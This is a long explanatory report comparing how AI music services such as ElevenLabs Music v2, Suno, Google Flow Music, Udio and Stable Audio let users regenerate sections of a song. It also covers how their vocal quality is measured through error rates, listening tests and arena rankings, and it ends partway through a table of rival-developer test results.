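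A generated chunk must last at least three seconds, although a kept slice can be as short as 50 milliseconds. To fix one mispronounced word, a developer therefore has to replace at least three seconds of the song, which is a bar and a half at 120 beats per minute. The new version may fix the word but also change the melody.

#### Conditioning, extensions and loops

A generation chunk can also use stored audio to guide new music without inserting the recording itself. The developer adds a slice of up to 30 seconds, called a conditioning reference, and sets its strength to low, medium (the default), high or xhigh. In one of ElevenLabs' examples, a 15-second slice of a stored song guides a new 15-second chorus at high strength. This suits a user who wants another take of a section that keeps its character.

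Conditioning strength controls how closely a chunk follows its chosen reference, which can come from anywhere in a stored song, while context adherence controls how closely it follows the neighbouring chunks. A reference in the first chunk influences the whole song. ElevenLabs uses this to make a song similar to an existing one, with a ten-second reference for the opening verse and none for the chorus that follows.

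An extension needs only the two basic kinds of chunk. ElevenLabs' example starts with a minute of techno, keeps the part from 0:10 to 0:50, and adds a new intro and outro of 30 seconds each, for a total of 100 seconds.

To make a loop, the plan uses the same slice twice with new music in between. ElevenLabs takes five seconds from a guitar recording, generates a three-second "glue" chunk that has to lead from the end of the slice back to its beginning, and then repeats the slice. Looping the full 13-second file would play two copies of the slice in a row without any glue, so the developer can avoid this by cutting off the second copy and looping the first eight seconds.

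### Switching from opera to heavy metal and back

ElevenLabs advertises that one song can move from opera to heavy metal and back "without breaking musical coherence". A hypothetical example shows how a developer would request this and where the plan format might make it difficult.

| Chunk | Time | Length | Main styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:00–0:40 | 40 s | Italian opera, soprano, full orchestra, 72 BPM |
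| 2 | 0:40–1:25 | 45 s | Heavy metal, distorted guitars, aggressive male vocals, 160 BPM |
| 3 | 1:25–2:00 | 35 s | Italian opera, soprano, full orchestra, 72 BPM |

Suppose the opera turns out well but the metal is weak. If the developer has stored the song, a second plan can keep 0–40 and 85–120 seconds and regenerate only the middle:

```json
{
  "chunks": [
    {"song_id": "SONG_ID", "range": {"start_ms": 0, "end_ms": 40000}},
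    {
      "text": "[Metal]\nBreak the gates and let the iron sing",
      "duration_ms": 45000,
      "positive_styles": ["heavy metal", "distorted guitars",
        "double bass drums", "aggressive male vocals",
        "palm-muted riffs", "dry studio sound", "160 BPM"],
      "negative_styles": ["opera", "soprano", "orchestral strings"],
      "context_adherence": "low"
    },
    {"song_id": "SONG_ID", "range": {"start_ms": 85000, "end_ms": 120000}}
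  ]
}
```

The first and last chunks have no lyrics or styles because their audio already exists. The new song also lasts two minutes. If the metal is still weak, the developer can resend the same plan for another attempt.

A user who writes "heavy metal" in the middle chunk of an opera and leaves everything else at its default may get an orchestra with electric guitars rather than a full change of genre. The first chunk sets the genre of the whole song, and the default context adherence keeps each chunk consistent with its neighbours, which here are also opera.

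The first-chunk rule and the advertisement are compatible if the first chunk sets only what later chunks leave out. ElevenLabs' samples fit this explanation, since their later chunks usually omit the genre and tempo. However, none of the samples changes genre, so they don't show what happens when a later chunk contradicts the first.

ElevenLabs' warning about a related function, Audio Reference, gives some reason for doubt. Audio Reference lets users of the web interface upload up to 30 seconds of music to guide the sound of a new song. ElevenLabs cautions that it may not work reliably when the request is very different from the upload, such as a rap song based on a jazz track. The middle of the example has a similar conflict between the text and the surrounding audio.

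The plan above is meant to reduce this conflict by describing the metal with seven styles, excluding the most obvious features of opera, and lowering the context adherence. Low adherence also makes a smooth transition less likely, but a listener may expect a sudden change at this point anyway. To reduce the conflict further, the developer could add a conditioning reference from another stored song that is metal throughout.

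When the original plan returns to opera in the last chunk, it has to bring back a soprano who stopped singing 45 seconds earlier, and writing "soprano" again does not specify the same voice. Once the song is in storage, the developer can regenerate the last 35 seconds with 0:10–0:40, the full 30 seconds allowed, as a conditioning reference at high strength.

A more cautious developer could avoid the first-chunk problem altogether by generating a two-minute opera and a 45-second metal song separately, so that each has a first chunk in its own genre. A third plan would then combine them:

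- 0–38.5 seconds of the opera
- a new three-second transition
- 1.5–43.5 seconds of the metal song
- another new three-second transition
- 86.5–120 seconds of the opera

This also adds up to two minutes, and the model generates only six seconds of transition. But the developer has done most of the genre switching by editing, so a good result would be weak evidence of the ability that ElevenLabs advertises.

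#### Sound effects inside the music

The plan has no field for the embedded sound effects that ElevenLabs advertises. The closest documented tool is a cue in curly braces, such as {scratching}. The opera in the example might end with {thunder}. The cue's position in the text indicates only roughly when the effect should come. The effect is part of the finished recording, so removing it means regenerating at least three seconds of music.

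ElevenLabs' Video to Music service is better suited to precise work. It composes a soundtrack for an uploaded video and can add matching sound effects from a separate model, SFX v3. Developers can download the music and the effects as separate files, so an editor can move a door slam without changing the music.

### Composer and the controls in each product

Composer brought section-by-section editing to ElevenMusic in August 2026. According to ElevenLabs' *Composer*, users can start with lyrics, an existing track, a prompt or a blank page. They can then change one section's style, tempo, energy, instrumentation, key or duration, swap sections, double a chorus or add an outro. Composer can also generate several takes of each section for the user to compare side by side and choose from.

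ElevenCreative has its own section editor. ElevenLabs' guide to the interface, *Music*, explains how to add and delete sections, drag them to a new length, and list styles to include or exclude. Users can also type requests such as "Make the chorus more energetic". The editor holds these changes until the user clicks Generate. Music v2 is still the default model, but users can select v2.5 from a menu.

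The table compares the controls that ElevenLabs documents for each product.

| Control | Composer | ElevenCreative | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lyrics for one section | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of a section | Yes | By dragging | In milliseconds |
| Tempo and key | Listed as section controls | Through styles or typed requests | Through styles |
| Several versions | Takes of one section, side by side | Variants of a song | By repeating the request |
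| Styles to exclude | Not documented | Yes | Yes |
| Context adherence | Not documented | Not documented | Three levels |
| Strength of a conditioning reference | Not documented | Not documented | Four levels |
| Slices from several stored songs | Not documented | Not documented | Yes |

Composer's particular advantage is that users can compare takes side by side. This helps because regenerating a section depends partly on luck, and songwriters can often recognise a good chorus more easily than they can describe one. The API offers the most precise control, but its users have to find the section boundaries themselves and write a new plan for every edit.

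### Who can use inpainting

ElevenLabs originally restricted inpainting through the API to large customers. On 7 June 2026, shortly before Music v2 reached the API, its upload page still limited the feature to "enterprise clients with access to the inpainting feature". By November, ElevenLabs had removed that sentence from the page, and its inpainting guide lists no such condition. Any use of the music API requires a paid subscription.

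The restriction has therefore probably ended for paying developers, although the evidence is a deleted sentence rather than an announcement. In the autumn, ElevenLabs also raised the upload limit from 20 to 100 songs per user per day, which fits this conclusion. People who use the website or Composer don't need API access to regenerate a section.

ElevenLabs checks every upload for copyright infringement and charges half the cost of the request if it finds any. Enterprise customers who use Zero Retention Mode, a privacy setting, can't store new songs for inpainting.

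### How surrounding audio guides a new section

ElevenLabs hasn't explained how its model takes the neighbouring audio into account. *SongEditor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do it. The research model, trained on about 700,000 songs, regenerates both the voice and the instruments in chosen lines of a song.

SongEditor generates its audio tokens autoregressively. It would therefore normally have access only to what came before, and could write a new verse without any information about the chorus that follows. Yang and colleagues solved this by changing the order of the song:

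1. the music before the gap
2. the music after the gap
3. the new section

By the time the model begins the new section, it has already processed both sides. A second network then turns the tokens into sound.

The two ends of the gap are not equally difficult. At the start, the model simply continues the existing music. At the end, the new section has to arrive at a fixed point with the right harmony, rhythm and voice. Yang and colleagues used two techniques to improve this second join. During training, they sometimes made the model continue past the end of the gap and predict the opening of the music that followed. When editing a song, they also generated several versions of the last three seconds and gave each version, *c*, the score

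log *P*(*k* | *b*, *c*, *l*, *s*).

Here *k* is the opening of the kept music after the gap, *b* is the music before it, *l* is the new lyrics and *s* is a ten-second sample of the desired style. The score is highest for the ending that makes the kept music the most likely continuation.

Yang and colleagues compared SongEditor with a version of VoiceCraft, a method for editing speech. They measured the phoneme error rate, the share of speech sounds in the lyrics that a recogniser finds wrong, missing or added. Thirty listeners also rated coherence (how well the new section fits the song) and smoothness (how natural the transitions sound) from 1 to 5.

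| System | Phoneme error rate | Coherence | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceCraft method | 35.23% | 3.48 | 3.63 |
| SongEditor | 20.82% | 3.82 | 3.53 |
| SongEditor without the choice of endings | Not reported | Not reported | 3.50 |
| SongEditor without either technique | 25.68% | 3.54 | 3.43 |

SongEditor got more of the words right and its sections fitted the song better, but its transitions were slightly less smooth than VoiceCraft's. Yang and colleagues suspect that inaccurate section boundaries in the training data made the transitions less smooth. They also found that repeated or missing lines were more common near the edges of an edit. The differences in smoothness are small, and the listening test used only 15 songs, so the benefit of choosing between endings (0.03 points) could easily be due to chance.

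How much of this applies to Music v2 is uncertain. If ElevenLabs uses a diffusion model, which refines the whole section at once, the end of a gap may be no harder to fill than the start. The gap-filling test with Stable Audio 3.0 also suggests that having music on both sides of a gap helps.

SongEditor gives users little control over the new section beyond its lyrics. M-A-P's more recent *YuE2* (2026) presents an open model that writes a score with melody, rhythm and chords, which a user can edit before the model performs it with vocals and accompaniment. An ElevenLabs plan contains no notes, so a user can request a sadder melody but can't edit individual notes.

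### What "unchanged" means and what can go wrong at a join

ElevenLabs makes its clearest promise to preserve audio in the API, where an audio reference chunk inserts a slice "unchanged". For Composer, it says that the rest of the track "stays untouched". The ElevenCreative guide is vaguer, saying that clicking Generate creates "a new version of the song" with all the changes. This could mean that the service either copies the other sections or regenerates them.

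Even in the API, an "unchanged" section may not be identical to the original. Each MP3 encoding discards some of the sound, so a kept section may differ very slightly after each edit. The service may also blend a few milliseconds on either side of a join to prevent a click. SongEditor shows that the difference can be larger. When Yang and colleagues compared transitions, the kept music after the join was a reconstruction from tokens, not the original recording.

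Users with uncompressed copies of both versions can check whether the kept section changed. They can line up the two copies of that section in an audio editor, invert one and play them together. Identical recordings cancel out completely, so any remaining sound is the difference between them.

A section kept unchanged can still sound wrong next to a new one. In the opera example, the last guitar chord of the old metal section may ring past 1:25, into the opera recording. That sound remains after the developer replaces the metal, and the new section's last chord may cut off at the join. The developer can avoid this by keeping the opera only from 1:27 and generating 47 seconds of metal, which gives the model two more seconds for the transition.

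Tempo can cause a similar problem. The plan fixes each chunk's duration, but the model may not match the requested tempo, so a chunk may end partway through a bar. At 160 beats per minute, 45 seconds of metal contain exactly 120 beats, or 30 bars of four. If the model produces 150 beats per minute instead, the section contains 112.5 beats, and the opera comes in halfway through a beat. Changing the key or speed of one section in Composer carries a similar risk, because the next section won't change to match.

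ElevenLabs has published no measurements of how often Music v2 or v2.5 produces a clean join, keeps the same singer or changes genre on request. It also hasn't shown how much the context adherence and conditioning strength levels affect the result. A coherence rating like the one for SongEditor would not show whether genre switching works, because a convincing metal section between two opera sections might score badly for being different. A useful test would generate the same switch many times and ask listeners separately whether the middle sounds like metal, whether the same soprano returns, and whether they can hear the edits.

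## Section editing in Suno, Google Flow Music and Udio

Suno, Google and Udio also let users regenerate part of a song, but users mostly mark the part on a waveform, a graph of the sound over time, instead of writing a composition plan. To compare the products, suppose a song at 120 beats per minute has good verses and a dull chorus. The chorus lasts eight bars, or 16 seconds, and comes twice, at 0:48 and 1:36. The user wants a better chorus in both places without changing the verses.

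### Suno's Song Editor

Suno introduced section replacement in October 2024 for subscribers to its two paid plans, Pro and Premier. According to Suno's *Replace Section* (2024), the user had to select between 10 and 30 seconds of the song. The 16-second chorus was within that range, but correcting a single wrong word would have meant replacing at least ten seconds of music. Suno's *Can I replace a section of a song?* explains that the user then edited the lyrics and chose between two new versions, and Suno built a new full song around the chosen one.

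In June 2025 Suno replaced this with a fuller Song Editor, again for Pro and Premier. Suno's *A whole new level of creative control* (2025) announced that users could reorder, rewrite and remake a track section by section. They could also upload songs of up to eight minutes and use sliders to set how strange, structured or close to a reference the results should be. The sliders roughly correspond to the strength levels in ElevenLabs' API.

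Suno's *How to Use*, a guide to the editor from the v5 period, gives the controls. To replace the chorus, a v5 user would:

1. Click the first chorus on the timeline, or highlight the exact stretch to replace.
2. Choose Replace and type a request such as "bigger, catchier chorus", or click Quick Replace to get a new version without a prompt. For new words, choose Edit Lyrics, rewrite them and click Replace Section.
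3. Compare the versions in the Edits Library and click Generate More if none is good enough.
4. Drag the boundary line on the waveform to adjust the transition between the old recording and the new one.
5. Do the same for the second chorus.

In the fourth step, the user can repair a bad join by ear, such as a new chorus that cuts off the last word of the verse. A developer using ElevenLabs' API would have to write a new plan with different times.

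The fifth step is the weak point because a second request may well produce a different tune, and the guide doesn't explain how to copy the new chorus to the later position. This is easier in ElevenLabs, where Composer can double a chorus and an API plan can insert the same slice of audio twice.

The Song Editor's other functions need only a click or two. To extend the song, the user clicks the plus sign at the end of the track and either enters a prompt or chooses Quick Extend. To crop, the user highlights a region and presses Delete. To reorder the song, for example to swap two verses quickly, the user drags a section by its name.

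A plus sign between two sections adds a new one. The user sets its length in beats, writes lyrics to fit, and previews two versions before choosing one. Beats are a better unit for music than milliseconds because 32 beats make eight bars at any tempo, while 16,000 milliseconds make eight bars only if the model plays at 120 beats per minute.

### Stems and notes in Suno Studio

In the Song Editor, a user mainly chooses which section of a song to change. Suno Studio, the workstation that Suno launched in September 2025, also lets the user change individual vocals or instruments within a section. *Suno Introduces Suno Studio*, the company's press release, describes a timeline with parallel tracks, on which users can arrange and layer stems and adjust their tempo, volume and pitch. Studio can also generate new vocals, drums or synthesizers to go with existing audio. For example, a user who dislikes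 only the drums in a chorus can generate new ones and keep the singing.

Subscribers can also get stems without opening Studio. Suno's *How to use* page on stem extraction describes two options, a split into vocals and instrumental or a fuller one into 12 tracks. Users can download the stems as MP3s, WAVs or "tempo-locked" WAVs, which set every stem to the song's average tempo. Tempo-locking helps when a producer wants to add a drum machine to a generated song whose tempo drifts slightly.

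Users can also export stems as MIDI, a format that stores notes instead of sound. A MIDI file records which key to play, when, how hard and for how long, and an instrument or program performs it. A producer can therefore correct one wrong note in a bass line, which requires special software in an ordinary recording.

Studio 2.0, released on 13 August 2026, added MIDI to Studio's own timeline. Phipps (2026), who manages the product, writes in *Introducing Studio 2.0* that it was the most requested addition. Users can import, record and edit notes, play them through a built-in synthesizer, and use a MIDI clip as a prompt for new audio. To fix the weak chorus, a user who can play a little could work out a better melody on a keyboard and have the model turn it into a full recording. Phipps doesn't specify how closely the generated audio follows the notes, but the feature still lets a songwriter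 fix the tune directly instead of generating versions until a good one appears.

Studio 2.0 also added:

- a chat bar, still in beta, that creates instruments, vocals and audio effects on request
- better stem separation, including for recordings made outside Suno
- automation, which changes a setting over time, such as the volume of the drums as the chorus approaches
- unlimited export of stems at 32 bits and 48,000 samples a second

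Phipps considers text prompts useful for inspiration but "no substitute" for playing a part on a keyboard or recording a real instrument. Dubspot's *Suno Studio 2.0 Adds MIDI, a Synth, and Unlimited Stem Export* (2026) reports that Studio runs in a web browser on a computer but not on phones, and that MIDI keyboards don't work with it in Safari.

### Editing in plain language with v6

With v6, in September 2026, Suno began letting users describe an edit instead of marking it. Shulman gives the example "Change the chorus so it's sung by a gospel choir". According to Suno's *v6 FAQ*, Simple Mode users don't need to know whether to use Cover, Remix or Extend, because the model selects the procedure. A single request, such as "Give both choruses a stronger tune and leave the verses alone", replaces the five steps above.

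The user gives up some control because the software now sets where the chorus begins. Suno hasn't said whether it copies the verses from the original recording or regenerates them to sound the same. Someone who needs the verses to stay exactly as they are would be safer marking the chorus by hand.

Users can also change a single word, as in Shulman's example of replacing "love" with "light". Suno states no minimum length for such an edit, while ElevenLabs' API has to regenerate at least three seconds.

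Two other v6 functions reuse material from existing songs. One takes a riff from a given moment in a song, isolates the guitar and builds a beat around it. The other combines several sources, such as the vocals of one song and the drums of another, with new lyrics. A Music v2 plan can only place slices of stored songs one after another, so it can't put the drums of one song under the voice of another.

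Users can keep working on a song made with v5, but any new audio comes from v6. A replacement chorus therefore comes from a different model than the verses around it, which may make the singer and the sound harder to match. Suno suggests Max Mode, which uses more credits, for keeping vocals and style consistent through a track and for songs longer than two minutes.

The table shows which Suno plans include each tool, with the date of the information.

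| Tool | Free | Pro | Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song Editor and 12-track stem extraction (June 2025) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Studio 2.0 (August 2026) | No | No | Yes |
| v6-mini (September 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| v6 and v6-wild (September 2026) | No | Yes | Yes |

Suno presents plain-language editing as a feature of v6 in general but doesn't specify which edits free users of v6-mini can make.

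### Google Flow Music

Google bought Flow Music, then called ProducerAI, in February 2026. In April it renamed the product and added functions for replacing and extending parts of a track. 9to5Google's *Google renames brand-new ProducerAI music editor to ‘Google Flow Music’* lists Google's sample requests, which include trying five variations of a guitar solo, turning a quiet piano intro into "a massive dubstep drop" and replacing several choruses at once. The song with the dull chorus needs the last of these, although Google doesn't promise that both choruses will get the same tune.

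In May, a week before Music v2, Google announced finer control. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) gives the examples of changing the language of some lyrics, the genre or the instruments in one portion of a song. Android Central's *Google I/O gets into a Flow* (2026) adds that users can highlight any part of the track before changing it. Replacing the chorus would then go roughly as follows:

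1. Highlight the first chorus, or name both choruses in the chat.
2. Choose Replace and describe the new version, with new lyrics if needed.
3. Ask for several variations and listen to them in the context of the song.
4. Keep the original until the replacement works.

The last step is advice from *Lyria 3.5 Flow Music Workflow for Video Soundtracks* (2026), a guide by Sonilo, which has a competing product for video makers. Google's help pages describe projects that keep a user's songs together, but Sonilo found no documented way to return to an earlier revision.

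On 24 July Google extended song generation, editing and stem splitting to Spaces, where users describe a musical instrument or small app in words and AI writes the software for it (Music Business Worldwide, *Google’s Flow Music adds song generation, editing and stem splitting to Spaces*, 2026). A user could presumably describe an app with one button that makes three new choruses and another that plays them in turn. Suno's chat bar can design audio effects in a similar way.

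Lyria 3.5 followed five days later with Selective Section Painting, which edits chosen parts of a track or grows a short melody into a full song. According to The Decoder's *Google's Lyria 3.5 music model now lets users edit individual track sections*, users can also adjust the tempo and duration of the vocals, drums, bass and other elements. Google DeepMind's *Lyria* page explains how to request a length for the whole song but gives no way to set the exact length of one section.

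*Edit a song* (2026), the documentation for an unofficial third-party service that connects other software to Flow Music, shows that a request to replace part of a song includes an instruction and the start and end times in seconds. For the example song, a developer would send one request for 48 to 64 seconds and another for 96 to 112. The service can also extend a song from any point by 1 to 300 seconds, a maximum that exceeds Lyria's three-minute limit for a single generation. The service can't edit audio that the user has uploaded, and a business that relies on it has no assurance that Google will keep it working.

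Google has offered Lyria 3.5 through the Gemini API, its developer service, since 4 September. Google (2026) describes it there as a model for creating tracks and does not mention section editing.

Flow Music seems to offer free users the most of the three. RGB.ir's *Google Flow Music, formerly Riffusion* found in August that all four plans, including the free one, listed stem downloads. The third-party documentation describes four stems (drums, bass, vocals and everything else), compared with Suno's 12. Sonilo reports that Google calls the core features free, but it is unclear whether they include section replacement.

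### Udio

Udio's editor, Sessions, dates from 25 June 2025, three weeks after Suno's Song Editor, and works in much the same way. It finds choruses and bridges automatically, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio, still battling copyright lawsuit from music majors*, so the user doesn't have to search for them. Udio's *Sessions* guide gives the steps for replacing one:

1. Start a session from the library or the song's page. The song must be the user's own.
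2. Enter Replace mode, highlight the chorus on the waveform and drag the edges into place.
3. Check in the lyrics panel which words fall inside the selection, and rewrite them there if necessary.
4. Click Replace.
5. Switch between Take 1 and Take 2, or undo the change if neither is good.

As in Suno's editor, the user must then repeat the process for the second chorus. The lyrics panel helps the user notice, before generating anything, that the selection includes the last word of the verse. Extensions work similarly. The user chooses an intro, another section or an outro, and can trim the song first so that the new part starts at a better place.

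Udio Sessions is open to all paying subscribers. Wieduwilt writes in *How to use Udio Sessions to extend, replace or compare different takes* that each edit previously produced a separate song file, which made it easy to lose track of versions. Wieduwilt recommends small, targeted changes over major overhauls.

Udio's main drawback is that users can't download the songs they edit. RouteNote's *Udio stops user downloads after UMG deal* reports that Udio ended downloads after its agreement with Universal, apart from a 48-hour window. Users therefore can't take an edited song to another program or release it elsewhere. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck* reports that Udio's replacement service will have four creation modes for fans, but it is unclear whether Sessions will be included.

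### Stable Audio 3.0

Stable Audio 3.0 can also edit audio by continuing it or filling gaps. A 16-second gap is within the range its developers tested, but the model doesn't generate vocals, so it could replace only an instrumental chorus or the backing track for separately recorded vocals. It works in latent frames of about 93 milliseconds, which limits how precisely an edit can start or end.

Its advantage is that people can run the open versions on their own computers. They can generate a hundred choruses overnight without paying for each one, and work on an unreleased recording without uploading it. A programmer can keep the random starting noise the same and change one word of the prompt to hear the difference. The model also stays the same for as long as the user keeps the files, whereas Suno's users lost v5 when the company retired it. The user needs suitable hardware and some technical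 skill, and has to follow the licence.

### How the controls compare

The table puts these tools next to Music v2's API.

| Product | Exact boundaries | Duration of a new section | Comparing takes | Stem export | API for section editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno Song Editor, v5 | Selected on the waveform; join adjustable afterwards | In beats | Two or more versions | Up to 12, as audio or MIDI | None documented |
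| Suno Studio 2.0 | On a multitrack timeline | Not documented | Variations of single stems | Yes, without limits | None documented |
| Flow Music, Lyria 3.5 | Highlighted in the track | Not documented | Several variations on request | Yes, on all plans | Unofficial only |
| Udio Sessions | Selected on the waveform | Not documented | Two takes, with undo | No downloads | None documented |
| Stable Audio 3.0 | To about a tenth of a second | Set by the gap | Unlimited when run locally | Not documented | Runs on the user's own computer |
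| ElevenLabs Music v2, API | In milliseconds | In milliseconds, 3 to 120 seconds | By repeating the request | Through a separate function | Yes |

Suno and Udio already let subscribers change one section of a song without touching the others when this became one of the main attractions of Music v2 in May 2026. Suno's subscribers had been able to do it for 19 months and had had a full editor for almost a year, while Udio's had had a full editor for 11 months. ElevenLabs itself had offered section replacement through its older inpainting API. Suno v5 users could also give a replaced section its own prompt, such as a request for heavy metal in the middle of an opera. Music v2 may do this more convincingly, but neither ElevenLabs nor Suno has published a test.

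The control that Music v2 offered to software was new. A single Music v2 plan can combine precise settings for each new section with exact slices of several stored songs. Suno, Google and Udio document nothing comparable for developers. An advertising company could produce 50 versions of a jingle this way, differing only in the ten seconds that name the local shop. In May, though, only companies with early access to the API could have tried this.

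Songwriters who wanted to edit by hand had more reason to choose Suno that month. Suno users could already adjust the join between sections after hearing it, set a new section's length in beats and rebuild a song from its stems. ElevenMusic has since added a comparable section editor, Composer. Suno has also expanded its MIDI features, while songwriters still can't enter specific notes for a chorus in a Music v2 plan.

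## Vocal quality and languages

ElevenLabs promised "better vocals" with Music v2, and Shulman called Suno's v6 models "more expressive", but neither company published test results. These claims also combine qualities that are worth separating, since a singer can pronounce every word clearly and still sound robotic.

### What "better vocals" can mean

| Quality | Typical fault | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
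| Intelligible words | The singer skips, repeats or mispronounces words | Software transcribes the song and compares the result with the lyrics |
| Correct pitch | Notes are flat or clash with the chords | Comparison with a score, or listeners' judgement |
| Natural timbre | The voice sounds metallic | Listeners' ratings |
| Expression | Every line has the same energy | Listeners' ratings |
| Consistency | The second verse seems to have a different singer | Software compares the voice at different points |

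Intelligibility is the easiest of these to measure. One measure is the phoneme error rate, which Yang and colleagues used for SongEditor. If a line has 20 sounds and the singer drops a three-sound word and gets one other sound wrong, the rate is 4/20, or 20%. Some researchers count whole words instead. *BARS* (2026), which presents a model for generating rap, also breaks the errors down by type. Missing words suggest skipped lyrics, added words suggest repetition, and wrong words suggest mispronunciation.

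However, the speech recogniser makes its own mistakes. In the *BARS* test, it got 5.1% of the words wrong even in the original rap recordings, so a generated rap with a 7% error rate might be almost as clear as a real one.

Pitch is harder to test because most generated songs have no score, so there are no correct notes to compare with the singing. Models that write a score first can be tested. M-A-P compared the melodies its YuE2 model planned with those in the finished recordings and found them about 95% alike, allowing for a change of key. When it compared each plan with a recording of a different plan for the same lyrics, the figure was 32%. Nobody can run this test on Music v2, because an ElevenLabs composition plan contains no notes.

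Timbre and expression need to be judged by listeners. For *SongCraft* (2026), a model that generates and edits songs, music professionals rated complete songs from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including how accurate the lyrics were. Scoring qualities separately can reveal trade-offs. For example, a version of the open model ACE-Step that generated 90 seconds of music did better than a 30-second version on how well voice and instruments fitted together, but worse on the lyrics.

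Software can measure how consistent a voice is by turning short stretches of singing into lists of numbers that represent the voice and calculating how similar the lists are. *BARS* uses this method to compare a generated rapper's voice with a reference recording, three seconds at a time. A researcher could use it to compare the first verse of a song with the last chorus, after separating the vocals from the instruments.

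Some researchers use models that predict listeners' scores, but these are still unreliable for judging singing. *TuneJury* (2026) describes one that ranked 13 music generators almost exactly as people did. In a further check, its scores depended on whether a song came with lyrics, but this doesn't show that it could judge the singing. SongBench, another automatic evaluator, scores vocals separately. In *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it to rate several commercial generators. It gave Suno v5 7.04 out of 10 and the newer v5.5 6.78, but human listeners rated v5.5 higher.

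### Blind listening and arena ratings

In a blind paired test, people hear two recordings made from the same prompt and choose the one they prefer without knowing which models made them. An arena collects thousands of these choices and converts them into ratings. *Music Arena* (2025) describes one where users enter their own prompts. A language model first identifies the generators that can handle each prompt, since some can't produce vocals and others don't accept lyrics.

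The most useful rankings for comparing Suno with ElevenLabs come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. According to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, only votes by the firm's own vetted evaluators count towards the current ratings. Each model produces one track per prompt, about three minutes long where possible. The firm brings all tracks to a similar loudness so that a model can't gain votes by producing louder tracks.

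The ratings reflect more than singing. Evaluators choose the track they prefer as a whole, so a good guitar part can make up for a dull voice. The models also write their own lyrics, so the test can't show how accurately they sing words that a user supplies. Evaluators can vote after ten seconds of each track, so they may miss a change in the voice in the second verse.

#### From a rating gap to a share of wins

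The ratings use the Bradley–Terry method, which assigns each model a strength and finds the strengths that best explain all the votes. Artificial Analysis then converts these to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is *d* points ahead of another should win this share of comparisons:

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, the ranking for songs with vocals, Suno v6 had 1144 points on 3 November 2026 and Music v2 had 1002. The gap is 142 points, so

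*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−142/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.44) ≈ 0.69.

Evaluators should therefore prefer Suno v6 to Music v2 in about 69 of 100 pairs. The true share probably lies between 66 and 72, since each rating has a 95% interval of ±18 points. The calculation assumes a scale factor of 400, as in chess, because Artificial Analysis doesn't state its own.

#### What the rankings show

The table compares the November ranking with an older one that Alibaba's Qwen team reproduced in July in its *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026). Each entry gives the rating, its 95% interval and the number of samples.

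| Model | Vocal ranking, July 2026 | Vocal ranking, 3 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suno v5 | 1095 ± 7 (9,699) | Not included |
| Suno v5.5 | 1170 ± 7 (8,999) | Not included |
| Suno v6 | Not included | 1144 ± 18 (3,037) |
| Suno v6-mini | Not included | 1132 ± 18 (3,151) |
| ElevenLabs Music v1 | 1022 ± 7 (8,962) | 999 ± 18 (3,214) |
| ElevenLabs Music v2 | Not included | 1002 ± 18 (3,259) |
| ElevenLabs Music v2.5 | Not included | 1016 ± 18 (3,220) |
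| Lyria 3 Pro | 1082 ± 7 (9,340) | 1048 ± 18 (3,158) |
| Lyria 3.5 | Not included | 1051 ± 18 (3,164) |
| Udio v1.5 Allegro | 968 ± 7 (8,267) | Not included |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 1091 ± 7 (9,178) | 998 ± 18 (3,206) |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | Not included | 1000, fixed (3,299) |

In November, Suno was clearly ahead of ElevenLabs. Even v6-mini, the version available to free users, should win about 66% of comparisons with Music v2.5, the newest ElevenLabs model. Google's Lyria 3.5 was in between and should win 55% against v2.5. MiniMax Music 3.0, a Chinese model with public weights, was level with Music v2.

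These figures give little support to ElevenLabs' claim of better vocals. Music v2 is three points ahead of Music v1, which corresponds to winning 50.4% of comparisons. Given the uncertainty, the true figure could be as high as about 54%, but a large improvement is unlikely. The vocals may still have improved in ways that preferences for whole tracks don't reveal, such as singing a user's lyrics more accurately. Music v2.5 is 14 points ahead of v2, also within the margin of error, and Mulliner made no claim about vocals when announcing it.

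Neither ranking includes the comparison that the press made in May, between Music v2 and Suno v5. It can't be inferred from the models that appear in both rankings, because the gaps between those models changed too much. MiniMax Music 2.6 was 69 points ahead of Music v1 in July and one point behind it in November. The two rankings also have different reference points. MiniMax Music 3.0 defines 1000 in the newer ranking, while an older model, FUZZ-1.1 Pro, defined it in July. Suno v5.5's score of 1170 therefore doesn't mean that it was better than v6, which scored 1144.

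Suno v5 and Music v2 do appear together in Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, an older ranking that covers only music without vocals. On 23 September, Suno v5 had 1137 points and Music v2 had 1050, so Suno v5 should win about 62% of comparisons between them. Music v2 was 48 points ahead of Music v1 in this ranking, so it should win 57% of comparisons with its predecessor. ElevenLabs seems to have improved the instruments more than the voices, although different listeners voted in the two rankings.

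Suno lost first place in the vocal ranking to a newcomer, ACE Music v1, in mid-November. 量子位's *全球AI音乐榜第一易主！中国黑马首次上榜就干翻Suno* (2026) reported on 15 November that ACE Music had entered with 1160 points, 16 more than Suno v6. That lead means winning 52% of comparisons, which is close to a tie. DoNews' *反超Suno，“中国黑马”登顶全球AI音乐榜* also called the lead small and partly a matter of chance. The company behind ACE Music has worked on synthetic singing since 2018. Suno v6 was still first in the instrumental ranking.

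### Tests by rival developers

Several developers have compared their own models with Suno. These tests are less independent than an arena, but some use the same lyrics for every model and evaluate the vocals separately. The most detailed is M-A-P's September 2026 test of YuE2, which used 192 requests (94 labelled Chinese and 98 English) and kept the clearer of two songs from each model.

The listeners were 62 paid experts with conservatory training or a background in audio AI research. They heard at least 30 seconds of each song without knowing which model made it. Each batch of 32 questions contained five hidden checks, such as two identical recordings, and M-A-P discarded any batch in which the listener failed more than one check.

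The table shows Suno's results. The third column is Suno's share of the experts' choices on vocals against YuE2, with ties counted as half a win for each side.

| Suno version | Phoneme error rate | Suno's share on vocals | 95% interval | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4.5 | 5.8% | 42.5% | 35.6–49.4% | 206 |
| v5 | 8.1% | 57.4% | 51.1–63.8% | 215 |
| v5.5 | 6.0% | 57.7% | 51.0–64.4% | 207 |
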